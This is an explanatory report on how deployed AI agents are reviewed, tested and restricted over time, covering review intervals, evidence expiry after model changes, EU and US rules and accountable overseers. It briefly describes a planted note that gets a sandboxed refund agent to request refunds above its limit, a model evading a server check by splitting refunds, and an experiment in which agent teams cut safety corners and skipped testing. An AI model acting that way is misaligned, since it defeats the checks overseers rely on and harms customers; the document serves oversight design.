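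Monitoring can show that a number has crossed a threshold, but it cannot confirm that a safeguard works. If no one has tried to get past the refund limit this month, the log looks the same whether or not the limit works. Someone has to attack the safeguard deliberately to find out, and these tests need their own schedule.

### R-BED's default intervals

Srivastava's method, R-BED, accordingly sets several intervals for each tier:

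| Tier | Automated signal check | Human review | Retest of safeguards | Longest authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 (strictest) | Daily | Weekly | Monthly | 90 days |
| T2 | Daily | Monthly | Quarterly | 180 days |
| T3 | Weekly | Quarterly | Every six months | 365 days |
| T4 | Monthly | Yearly | Yearly | 365 days |

On T1 and T2, an independent party must also verify the results once per period. Srivastava presents all these figures as illustrations that are not based on data, and each organization would have to replace or justify them.

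Under the interval formula, a fault on T1 that harms 10 people a day causes an average of 5 harms if the automated check can detect it, 35 if only a human reviewer can, and about 150 if it shows up only when someone retests the safeguards. On T4, the same fault causes about 1,825 harms if only a human reviewer can detect it. That may be tolerable for the trivial harms that belong on T4, but if the original rating was wrong, more serious harms could continue for an average of half a year before anyone looked.

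### When a change makes the evidence out of date

A calendar cannot anticipate a new model version. R-BED therefore also reacts to changes, depending on how big the change is and how much a piece of evidence relies on the changed component:

| How much the evidence relies on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
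| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support the existing authorization until a set deadline, but it cannot justify giving the system more authority. Once evidence is invalid or has passed its hard expiry date, the claim it supported becomes unresolved, and the named authority must reconsider the authorization if it relied on that evidence. A team cannot avoid this by leaving the list of components blank, because under Srivastava's rules, evidence without such a list needs a retest after any change larger than a patch.

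The results depend on judgments about what counts as critical. In the refund example, a major model change invalidates the evidence for the server's refund limit only because Srivastava treats the model as critical to it. That judgment is debatable, since the server is supposed to block oversized refunds whatever the model does. The cautious choice is still to treat the model as critical, because a new model might get around the server's check, for example by splitting one large refund into several small ones.

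A Friday-night switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, like the one in June, would presumably count as a major change. The retailer would have no valid evidence for its refund limit until someone reran the test. An automated test might take an hour, so a deployer that keeps its tests ready to run can recover much faster from losing a model. None of this helps if a provider changes a model without telling its customers.

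### What a reviewer should ask for

The Cyber Daily opinion article *Australian AI agents need expiration dates, not just permissions* proposes a simple form of review called an authority lease. An agent gets permission to do a defined job for a fixed period, such as 30 days, and loses it unless a named owner renews it. Five days before the permission expires, the owner has to report whether the job still needs doing, which permissions the agent could do without, when people had to step in, and how much damage a mistake would do to the business.

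The article also recommends counting the permissions that each renewal removes, which would show whether the reviews change anything. A small company has the resources to start this next week. But a busy owner who wants to keep the agent could deal with all four points in ten minutes without testing anything.

R-BED requires evidence that is harder to produce through paperwork alone. For serious harms, testers must force failures, attack the safeguards, and check what happens during a partial outage or when the monitor fails. Srivastava also wants companies to test the people who approve an agent's actions by planting errors among real cases at a normal workload. This measures how many errors the approvers catch and how often they reject correct actions. Someone who approves nearly everything within seconds is probably not reading it. If approvers cannot block or reverse an action, R-BED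 gives the company no credit for having them.

Small tests of this kind provide limited evidence. Staff who intervene in time in all ten drills could still have a true success rate as low as 69%, at 95% confidence.

If an incident has occurred since the last review, the reviewer should also ask whether the repair works. For serious harms, R-BED requires someone outside the team that made the repair to verify it. The company must also change at least one part of its evaluation, because the old evaluation did not prevent the incident.

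### How much clean testing supports a step down

A step down uses the same calculation as a test before launch. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below roughly 3 / *n* at 95% confidence. The table also gives the larger number of trials needed if one fails.

| To show that the failure rate is below | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
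| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

A company should choose the acceptable failure rate before the test, as Srivastava requires, and report every attempt. An agent that fails 1% of the time has only a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. If its developers can run the test ten times and submit the best result, the chance rises to 40%.

A busy system can reach these numbers. If clerks check 100 refunds a day, they need about 30 days to check 2,995. An agent that drafts ten contracts a week would need almost six years to produce that many, so its deployer would have to add simulated cases, accept weaker evidence or keep the restrictions.

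The trials must also resemble real use. If testers send the same easy request 2,995 times, they learn little about how the system handles any other. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much results change when a model has to succeed repeatedly on similar tasks. The test has 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming, arranged in groups of four close variants. The researchers, at Google, gave the prompts to 18 models and compared how often a model was right on a single try, whether it could solve a group at least once, and whether it was right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

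The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries and solved every group at least once, but on average they were consistently right on only 85.8% of the groups. Much of this drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time has only an 89% chance of being right four times in a row (0.97⁴). The gap was far larger for weaker models. One solved nearly every group at least once but was consistently right on fewer than a fifth of them. A reviewer who saw that model succeed once would have learned little about its day-to-day behavior.

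Kelly and colleagues chose tasks on which a failure would be surprising, so their percentages do not predict how often an agent will fail at its own job. Their method is more useful for a review. Before stepping the refund agent down, testers could repeat each request several times and vary the wording, the order of the items and the photographs of damaged goods. Photographs deserve extra attention because visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the study, and more reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text.

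### The refund agent's limited pilot

Srivastava's fictional refund agent shows how a company might loosen restrictions in stages. The agent starts in a sandbox, a test environment where no real money moves. In 3 of 20 early tests, a planted note gets it to request a refund above its limit. Once the server check is in place, none of the 60 forced refunds goes through, and 60 attempts to see another customer's data also fail. Both results are within the company's 10% limit.

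Srivastava considers a 10% limit acceptable only for a restricted pilot in which people still approve refunds, and far too high for general release. The pilot covers 5% of requests and ends after 30 days. Staff compare attempted and completed refunds every day and hold a drill every week. The authorization ends early if an oversized refund goes through, a drill fails, or anyone changes the version of the model, a tool or the server check. The person who signs the authorization can't be the evaluator or the manager whose business benefits. The server checks are supposed to prevent failures, and the 5% cap limits how many customers a failure could affect.

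A successful pilot would justify a further step, but perhaps only to 25% of requests. The retailer's agent would handle 5,000 requests a day at full volume, so the pilot covers 250 a day, or 7,500 in total. If none of these leads to an unauthorized refund, the rate is probably below 0.04%, which could still mean two unauthorized refunds a day at full volume. Most of the customers would also be honest, so the pilot would provide little evidence about determined attackers, and the forced attempts would have to continue.

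### What happens if nobody reviews in time

A missed review has to lead to something, and organizations have chosen different defaults.

| If nobody acts by the deadline | Example | Who is protected | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to operate ends | A defense contractor's computer system | People whom the system could harm | The operator and its users |
| The restriction ends | An order to restrain a patient | The person or company under restriction | People whom the restriction protected |
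| The restriction continues | Unit watch; the order on Fable 5 | People whom the restriction protects | The soldier or company under restriction |

Whoever would lose from a missed review has a reason to make sure it happens. If the retailer's agent loses its permission on day 30, the head of payments will chase the missing test results on day 25. If a government's order lapses on day 30, officials have to give a reason to renew it. When restrictions continue by default, the officials who could lift them lose nothing by waiting.

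This suggests the default should depend on who is late. A deployer that fails to submit its evidence should lose its permission. If it submitted everything on time and the authority has a backlog, a short extension under the existing restrictions is fairer, like the one available to defense contractors who had applied on time. Letting the restrictions lapse would make customers bear the consequences of the authority's delay. Lapsing is a reasonable default only when the restriction is itself dangerous, as restraint is, or when officials imposed it with little evidence.

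Ending a system's permission entirely can cost more than the fault would. If there is a 20% chance that the retailer's agent is still paying ten wrong $40 refunds a day, the expected loss is $80 a day. Stopping the agent could require about 52 clerks to do its work. It would be better to withdraw only its permission to pay refunds and let it keep answering questions about deliveries. Srivastava's similar fallback for serious harms lets a system keep running under restrictions after the evidence has expired, but only if a tested safeguard outside the model still blocks the harm.

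### When supervision should end

Some risks decline but never disappear, so a regime that requires zero risk will never release anyone from supervision. A well-documented example is clozapine, which doctors prescribe for severe schizophrenia when other drugs have not worked. It can cause severe neutropenia, a shortage of white blood cells that can lead to fatal infections, but regular blood tests can detect this in time to intervene.

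A US program required these tests weekly at first, then every two weeks, then monthly, with the results in a database that pharmacists could see, according to HealthDay's *FDA Makes Access to Clozapine Easier for Patients With Schizophrenia*. The danger is greatest in the first 18 weeks. A problem that starts at a random moment goes undetected for an average of three and a half days with weekly tests and about 15 days with monthly tests. The longer delay is acceptable later because fewer problems start then. If new cases become a quarter as common, testing every four weeks instead of weekly leaves the same average number undetected.

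On February 24, 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped expecting doctors, pharmacies and patients to take part in the program, as its *Information on Clozapine* (2025) announced, and it formally removed the program on June 13. Pharmacies no longer need a reported test result to supply the drug, but FDA (2025) still recommends blood tests at the same intervals and says that the risk never reaches zero.

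The agency had asked whether the risk had changed since it approved clozapine in 1989, whether doctors now understood the risk better, and to what extent they carried out the tests. It drew on 20 years of data from several health care systems. Its advisers agreed that testing should continue but no longer saw a need for the program's paperwork and training. Patients and caregivers told them that the program sometimes kept people from getting the drug. The data came from years when patients had to be tested to get the drug, so they cannot show whether doctors will test as often without that requirement.

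An AI regime could end in the same two stages. The deployer would first lengthen the intervals between reviews as the system's record grew. Later, the named authority could stop requiring renewals while the deployer kept its monitors running. To justify this, the deployer would need evidence that staff do the checks without being forced to and that the requirement imposes a real burden. An agent with a new model should go back to short intervals, just as a new patient starts with weekly tests however safely others have taken clozapine.

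### The waiting periods of November 2026

AI developers have begun to set their own time limits on using a new model to build the next one. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive outlined principles for legislation and voluntary first steps for the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). When Anthropic finishes training a new frontier model that goes beyond what existing models can do, it will wait 14 days before using it in research on more capable successors. Amodei called this an experiment. The proposed law would require all leading developers to wait 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could extend the period.

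Anthropic also delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the company wanted more time to improve its safeguards, was not responding to an incident, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models.

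Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, used their model to estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which they consider a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Research continues during the six weeks, so Anthropic loses much less than six weeks of progress.

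They expect the waiting periods to cause more delay, because these would apply to each new model. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait the whole time AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland calls the assumptions behind the longer delays generous, since the rule would have to start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement.

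*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence (ASI), AI far beyond human ability. It estimates a delay of 126 days from a 60-day wait and 37 days from a 14-day wait. Developers would keep using their previous AI model during the wait, and it would be only slightly worse. Because both estimates come from one model, their agreement adds little confidence.

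Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. The delay could well be costly for Anthropic and still make little difference to when dangerous systems arrive. Its value depends more on what the company fixes in those weeks than on how long it lasts. The same report cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, any fixed interval covers about twice as much change as it did a year ago.

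The 14-day wait also differs from a review because it ends automatically. A developer could test a model intensively during those days, but the wait does not require anyone to find the model safe before using it. The training delay is closer to a review because it has a date and a condition. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that outsiders saw neither the original schedule nor the start of training, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. The company has begun to work with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. They may be able to check the dates, but Anthropic has not announced any power for them to extend the delay.

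## Who decides, and what does current law require of them?

Anthropic alone decides whether its training delay has lasted long enough, and companies also make most decisions about restricting AI systems in use on their own. Laws in the European Union and the United States give some officials and employees their own duties. The EU's rules are the most complete, but it postponed a large part of them in July 2026.

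### Who must act under the EU AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility among providers, deployers and national market surveillance authorities, the regulators that police products on sale. Most of its duties concern systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their intended use. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the current text.

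Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it while it runs. They must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it with a button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If a deployer has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authority without undue delay. The article sets no date for reviewing the suspension.

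Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyze data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers must report as soon as they establish a causal link to the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, according to European Union's *Article 73* (2024). The outer limits run from two to 15 days, as Jones Walker (2025), a law firm, summarized them:

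| Incident | Latest report after the company becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

One purpose of these reports, according to the European Commission (2025), is to let authorities take corrective measures in time. Under Article 79, authorities can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that presents a risk and breaks the rules, within at most 15 working days. If an authority then restricts or prohibits the system, the measure counts as justified unless another member state or the Commission objects within three months.

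Suppose a staffing agency uses a tool that ranks job applicants, and a recruiter notices that it puts women with career breaks at the bottom. The agency would have to suspend the tool and notify the provider and the authority. If the ranking broke discrimination law, the provider would have 15 days to report it. The authority could then order a correction. Each step has someone responsible for it, but the recruiter could miss the pattern, which may be visible only across hundreds of applicants.

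### What the EU postponed

The staffing agency does not have to do any of this yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the rules on classifying high-risk systems, the requirements for those systems, and the duties of their providers and deployers. The regulation cites late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up their authorities.

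| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Human oversight (Article 14); deployers' monitoring and suspension (Article 26) | December 2, 2027, for the eight sensitive areas; August 2, 2028, for regulated products |
| Monitoring after launch and incident reports (Articles 72 and 73) | Formally since August 2, 2026, but sources disagree |
| Procedure for systems that present a risk (Article 79) | Since August 2, 2026 |
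| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Since December 2, 2026 |

Sources disagree about when Articles 72 and 73 apply because the regulation postponed only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and these two articles are in another chapter. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists them as applicable since August 2026 to high-risk systems in certain regulated products. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says incident reporting will start in December 2027 and August 2028, together with the other rules for high-risk systems.

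The central bank's reading seems more workable. Articles 72 and 73 bind only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules the EU postponed include those that define such systems. A provider could therefore argue that it has no high-risk system to monitor yet. But this isn't explicit in the regulation, so a careful provider would report a death now.

The same gap weakens Article 79. An authority can already investigate the applicant-ranking tool, but it can order a correction under that article only if the tool does not comply with the AI Act. Until December 2027, the Act sets no oversight or accuracy requirements for the tool, so the authority would have to rely on other law, such as the rules against discrimination.

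Many existing systems will stay exempt even after these dates. A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the start date for that system can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not significantly changed. Treating a major change as an event trigger makes sense, but this rule also gives providers a reason to delay a large safety repair, because the repair could end the exemption.

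The EU also dropped the binding template it had intended for monitoring plans. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027. Companies will be freer to fit their plans to their products, but authorities may find the plans harder to compare.

The new ban on sexual images creates a duty that continues after launch. A general-purpose image tool is illegal to sell if it foreseeably and repeatedly produces such images and lacks adequate safeguards, including measures to correct reported misuse. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). A provider in xAI's position after January's uproar over Grok would now have to show European regulators that its safeguards work, including against people who try to get around them.

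None of the high-risk rules would cover the retailer's refund agent. The head of payments gets her authority only from the retailer.

### The AI Office and general-purpose models

The European Commission's AI Office oversees providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and serve as the basis for other companies' products. Its enforcement powers over these providers began on August 2, 2026. On August 29 it sent its first formal requests for information, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq. One set covered the models' safety and security, outside evaluations, and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but a senior official reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

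A provider that ignores such a request or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. Businesses that build on a model can also file a complaint if its provider may have broken the Act, which gives deployers an official way to report such problems when they cannot fix them themselves.

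The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these models, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets deadlines for regular updates. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to reassess their safety framework at least once a year and to update their report on each of their most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or another exception applies. After a serious incident, they send a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, then further reports at least every four weeks until they resolve it, and a final report within 60 days after that. Scheduled follow-up reports make it less likely that a problem will stay open in a database for years, as the Osprey's hazards did.

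The AI Office also supervises some finished systems, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying model and those built into very large online platforms. A chatbot that Anthropic builds on its own model generally falls under the AI Office, while another company's agent built on the same model falls under a national authority. If one fault in the model affected both, the two regulators would have to coordinate. A national authority can ask the AI Office to act on a system the Office supervises, but the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

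For these systems, the AI Office can accept a company's promises and make them binding. It can reopen the case if the facts change materially, the company breaks its promises, or the information it gave was wrong. It can also impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of noncompliance, or up to €5 million a day for a company with €36.5 billion in yearly turnover. X Corp's promises to Indonesia had no comparable published penalty. The regulation does not set a date on which anyone must check whether a company has kept its promises.

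### Rules in the United States

The United States has no general law on supervising AI systems in use. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set rules for federal agencies' own AI in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for such AI, including testing before use, ongoing monitoring, operator training and human oversight.

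The memorandum also requires an impact assessment with a plan for reassessment, the results of an independent review, and the signature of the person who accepts the risk. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet the minimum practices, unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver. This process resembles the military practice of having an official accept a hazard, but reviewers must also plan when to reassess the system. However, the agency chooses the interval, and missing the date does not automatically end its permission to use the system.

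California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, applies to developers of very large models. Those developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can seek fines for violations, but the law gives no official the power to restrict a model because it is dangerous.

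The April 2026 bank guidance, known as SR 26-2, does not cover generative or agentic AI. Banks are expected to validate and monitor their conventional credit models, but the guidance has no equivalent for an AI agent that answers customers.

| Rule | Trigger | Tier | Operating restrictions | Review interval | Named authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Serious incident or sign of risk | None after launch | Suspension; correction, restriction or ban | None for the restrictions | Overseers whom the deployer assigns; national authority |
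| EU rules for general-purpose models, with the Code of Practice | Incident or relevant change | Risk tiers that the provider defines | AI Office can require changes or restrict the model | Six months for reports on top models; one year for frameworks | AI Office; people whom the provider makes responsible |
| OMB M-25-21 | High-impact use or failure to meet the practices | One category | Agency must stop noncompliant use | Set by the agency | Person who accepts the risk; chief AI officer for waivers |
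| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Thresholds that the developer defines | None by the state | One year for the framework | None with power to restrict |
| SR 26-2 | Not for generative or agentic AI | Not for generative or agentic AI | Not for generative or agentic AI | Not for generative or agentic AI | Not for generative or agentic AI |

None of these rules combines fixed tiers with an expiry date for permission to operate. The EU has the strongest powers to restrict a system, while OMB comes closest to holding one identifiable person accountable for the decision to keep using one.

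### What a named person needs

Naming someone can simply determine who takes the blame. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The system failed to identify her and brake. The case ended five years later when the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment (RAND, *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?*, 2025). Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, but they also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the inattention that automation encourages.

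The driver had the authority to stop the car, but she also had to stay alert for long periods while it drove itself. Patriot crews had much the same job. Article 14 requires providers to make overseers aware of automation bias, but awareness alone does little to keep people alert when they have nothing to do for hours.

Approving an AI system's actions one by one keeps people busier, but they may still stop reading what they approve. If one refund in 100 is wrong, a clerk who approves every refund without looking will be right 99% of the time. Only a count of the errors caught can reveal that the clerk isn't looking, and the planted errors that Srivastava recommends would provide that count.

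The clerk also needs enough time. Someone who must approve 800 refunds in an eight-hour shift has 36 seconds for each. If a proper check of the order and the warehouse record takes three minutes, one clerk can check 160 refunds per shift, so the retailer needs five clerks. If it employs only one, it has in effect decided that most refunds will go out without a proper check, even if its policy requires one.

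Authority has to include the power to stop the system without waiting for anyone else to agree. If the head of payments must first persuade the sales department, the agent keeps paying wrong refunds while they discuss it. She also needs a working control, such as a switch that removes the agent's access to the payment system. Asking the provider's help desk to stop the agent is much slower.

The head of payments can use that power well only if the right information reaches her. On a unit watch, the clinician understands the risk and the commander has the authority, so the watch depends on the two of them talking. With AI, the provider may know that a new model behaves differently, the clerks may see odd refunds, and the finance team may see the losses. Each should have a duty to tell her by a set deadline, because she cannot ask about a problem she doesn't know exists.

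A single person is also off duty most of the time, since someone who works 40 hours a week for 46 weeks a year is at work for 1,840 of the year's 8,760 hours, or 21%. The order on Fable 5 arrived after 5 p.m. on a Friday. The head of payments therefore needs a deputy who can act at night and during her vacations. A sensible division would let the deputy impose restrictions alone but let only the head of payments loosen them, because a needless restriction is usually easier to undo than a loss.

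The last condition is independence from whoever profits from the system. A sales manager whose bonus depends on the agent's volume has a reason to call 38 wrong refunds a minor glitch. But independence can leave a safety team isolated. Hyperdimensional's *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'* points to the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia. In both cases, safety teams had raised concerns about the faults that later destroyed the shuttle, and others ignored them, partly because the organization treated safety as a formality.

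This is a good argument against giving a separate team all the responsibility and no power, but a weaker one against independence, because a safety team that could have stopped the launch would have been harder to ignore. The people who build and run a system should still have to look for faults, but someone whose pay does not depend on the system should decide whether it may stay in use.

### A safety lead among AI agents

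An experiment with AI agents offers some direct evidence on naming a responsible party. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, using the same model for both in each comparison. In each team, a project manager agent divided the work among eight coders. The experiment covered five of Anthropic's Claude models, with about 30 runs for most combinations of model and setup.

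In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. They had two goals: catch at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. The lowest possible average cost was therefore

(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445.

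The agents could not meet both goals, and teams sacrificed safety more often than single agents did. With the strongest model, Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most 5 for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points. A developer therefore can't use a test of one agent, or a test on a different task, to predict how safely a team will act.

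The coders tended to stay within their own part of the program. Teams tested the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, less often discovered that it missed patients, and less often tried to fix the problem when they found it. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap. That supports the idea that responsibility had become diffuse, but another AI model labeled the behaviors, and this kind of analysis cannot prove that they caused the gap. The link was weaker in the news task.

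The researchers then tried several ways to organize the teams:

| Change to the team | Result in the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| Reviewers check each coder's work, even with instructions to consider safety | Did not close the gap |
| Every coder is told to take personal responsibility for safety | Did not close the gap |
| Coders must escalate safety concerns to the manager | Did not close the gap |
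| All agents share a group chat | Helped partly with two models |
| The manager writes a document on safety requirements | Helped modestly and inconsistently |
| One coder is safety lead and may change any part of the program | About 26 points safer than an ordinary team, but uneven across models |
| Safety lead and document together | About 32 points safer; the only change that worked reliably |

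Unlike the agents in the unsuccessful arrangements, the safety lead had both a duty to check the whole program and the power to repair it. An escalation rule gives the manager nothing to decide if no coder looks beyond its own part. Making everyone responsible also failed, much as bystanders may each wait for someone else to help.

The combination worked less well in the news task for one model, Opus 4.6, where a gap of 8 points remained. In a third set of tasks, which involved writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead with authority over the team raised one older model's work above the single-agent level.

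These results apply most directly to a company that deploys a team of agents. Such a company should make one agent the safety lead and still name a person who can stop them all. The results are weaker evidence about human organizations, because AI agents do not get tired, fear for their careers or hope for a bonus, and no agent in the experiment had a reason to obstruct the safety lead. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested only Claude models. Even so, a company that relies on reviewers or a general appeal to be careful should not assume that somebody will check the whole system.

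### Amodei's proposals

The Amodei essay of November 30 proposes giving more people outside the developers a say. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists its five elements for a law on frontier AI:

- Developers would assess risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
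- Evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
- A waiting period would apply before a powerful new model could help build its successor.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

Government agencies or outside organizations they license would do the testing, according to a summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion article that opposes the plan. The government could block training and internal use as well as commercial release, through a defined administrative process. This would address one complaint about the order on Fable 5, which lacked such a process. The plan is less relevant to ordinary deployers because it covers a few developers' strongest models, not what a retailer's agent does with them.

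A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to a few congressional offices in September was more limited. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, told critics of the leaked text that the aim was for the Commerce Department to ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes his reply. Requiring a court's approval restrains officials who might block a model for political reasons, but the process takes time, and the model may already be in use.

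The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Cimino said that Anthropic wanted this done only narrowly and in return for strong federal rules, but the blogger did not consider the draft's federal standard strong. thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's November essay opposes broadly overriding state law and presents the five elements as a minimum.

### The charge of regulatory capture

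Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. David Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). In August 2026 he compared a proposed federal testing body to the DMV, the state offices where Americans wait in line for driver's licenses. He expected models to be held up in a similar queue while China moved ahead.

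In a September post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), Sacks argued that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down without any law because they had a duopoly on the most advanced AI. He added that they already had commercial reasons to be careful, since they could face large claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Anthropic has since voluntarily delayed its next model, which partly supports him, but the delay does not bind its competitors.

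Amodei's November essay drew similar objections. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, said that incumbents would write the rules and shut others out, and that Amodei had offered no way to keep regulators in check (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* had argued, in response to his September essay, that costly rules would stifle new companies.

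The cost argument depends on which companies a law covers. Rules that apply only to companies with very large models or revenues would not burden a small startup until it became a serious competitor. The rules could then discourage it, especially if it had to wait months for a test. A law could limit this danger by setting testers a deadline and giving them enough staff to meet it.

The objection about evaluators is harder to answer. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative reports that part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. These ties do not prove that either organization's findings are biased.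 But an evaluator that could lose $200 million a year by displeasing a client does not meet the condition of independence, and rivals would have good reason to object if METR judged their models.

Others think the plan is too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, while Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable. President Trump dismissed the September calls for a slowdown. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, a bill has a better chance because Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but the White House may still resist it.

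Members of both parties had introduced bills by September. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of advanced AI to maintain ways to suspend or shut down their systems. Under the Frontier Act, the commerce secretary could restrict or suspend a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". A new under secretary could license independent organizations to assess the companies.

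Licensing would help ensure that evaluators are competent, but a developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator can still replace a strict one. To prevent this, the government could assign evaluators to companies and pay the evaluators from a fee that all large developers share. It could also bar evaluators from judging a company that recently employed them or a close relative, and apply the same rule to its own officials.

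## Where do the military and clinical models fail when applied to AI?

Unit watch and hospital observation depend on facts about people. A soldier is in one place at a time, often gets better with treatment, and usually has colleagues who want them to recover. An AI system may differ on all three points, so anyone who copies the rules has to check which rules still make sense.

### One patient, many copies

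When a clinician places a soldier under watch, everyone knows who is being supervised, and it will be the same person next week. An AI model runs as many copies at once, and a provider can sell it under different names with different limits. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with different safeguards, as were the version 5 models before them. The model can also change mid-conversation, when a filter stops Fable 5.1 and another model takes over. Anthropic found that this switch made the system's behavior slightly worse on several measures.

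When many organisations use copies of the same model, a fault in it can do more harm in total while being hard for any one of them to detect. Suppose 2,000 retailers use the same model to handle refunds, each receives 5,000 requests a day, and a fault causes one wrong refund per 100,000 requests. Each retailer would see a wrong refund about once every 20 days, far below a trigger of ten a week, but together they would pay 100 wrong refunds a day. A nurse can judge one patient without knowing how the other wards are doing, whereas a retailer that looks only at its own agent sees just 0.05% of the requests that could reveal the fault.

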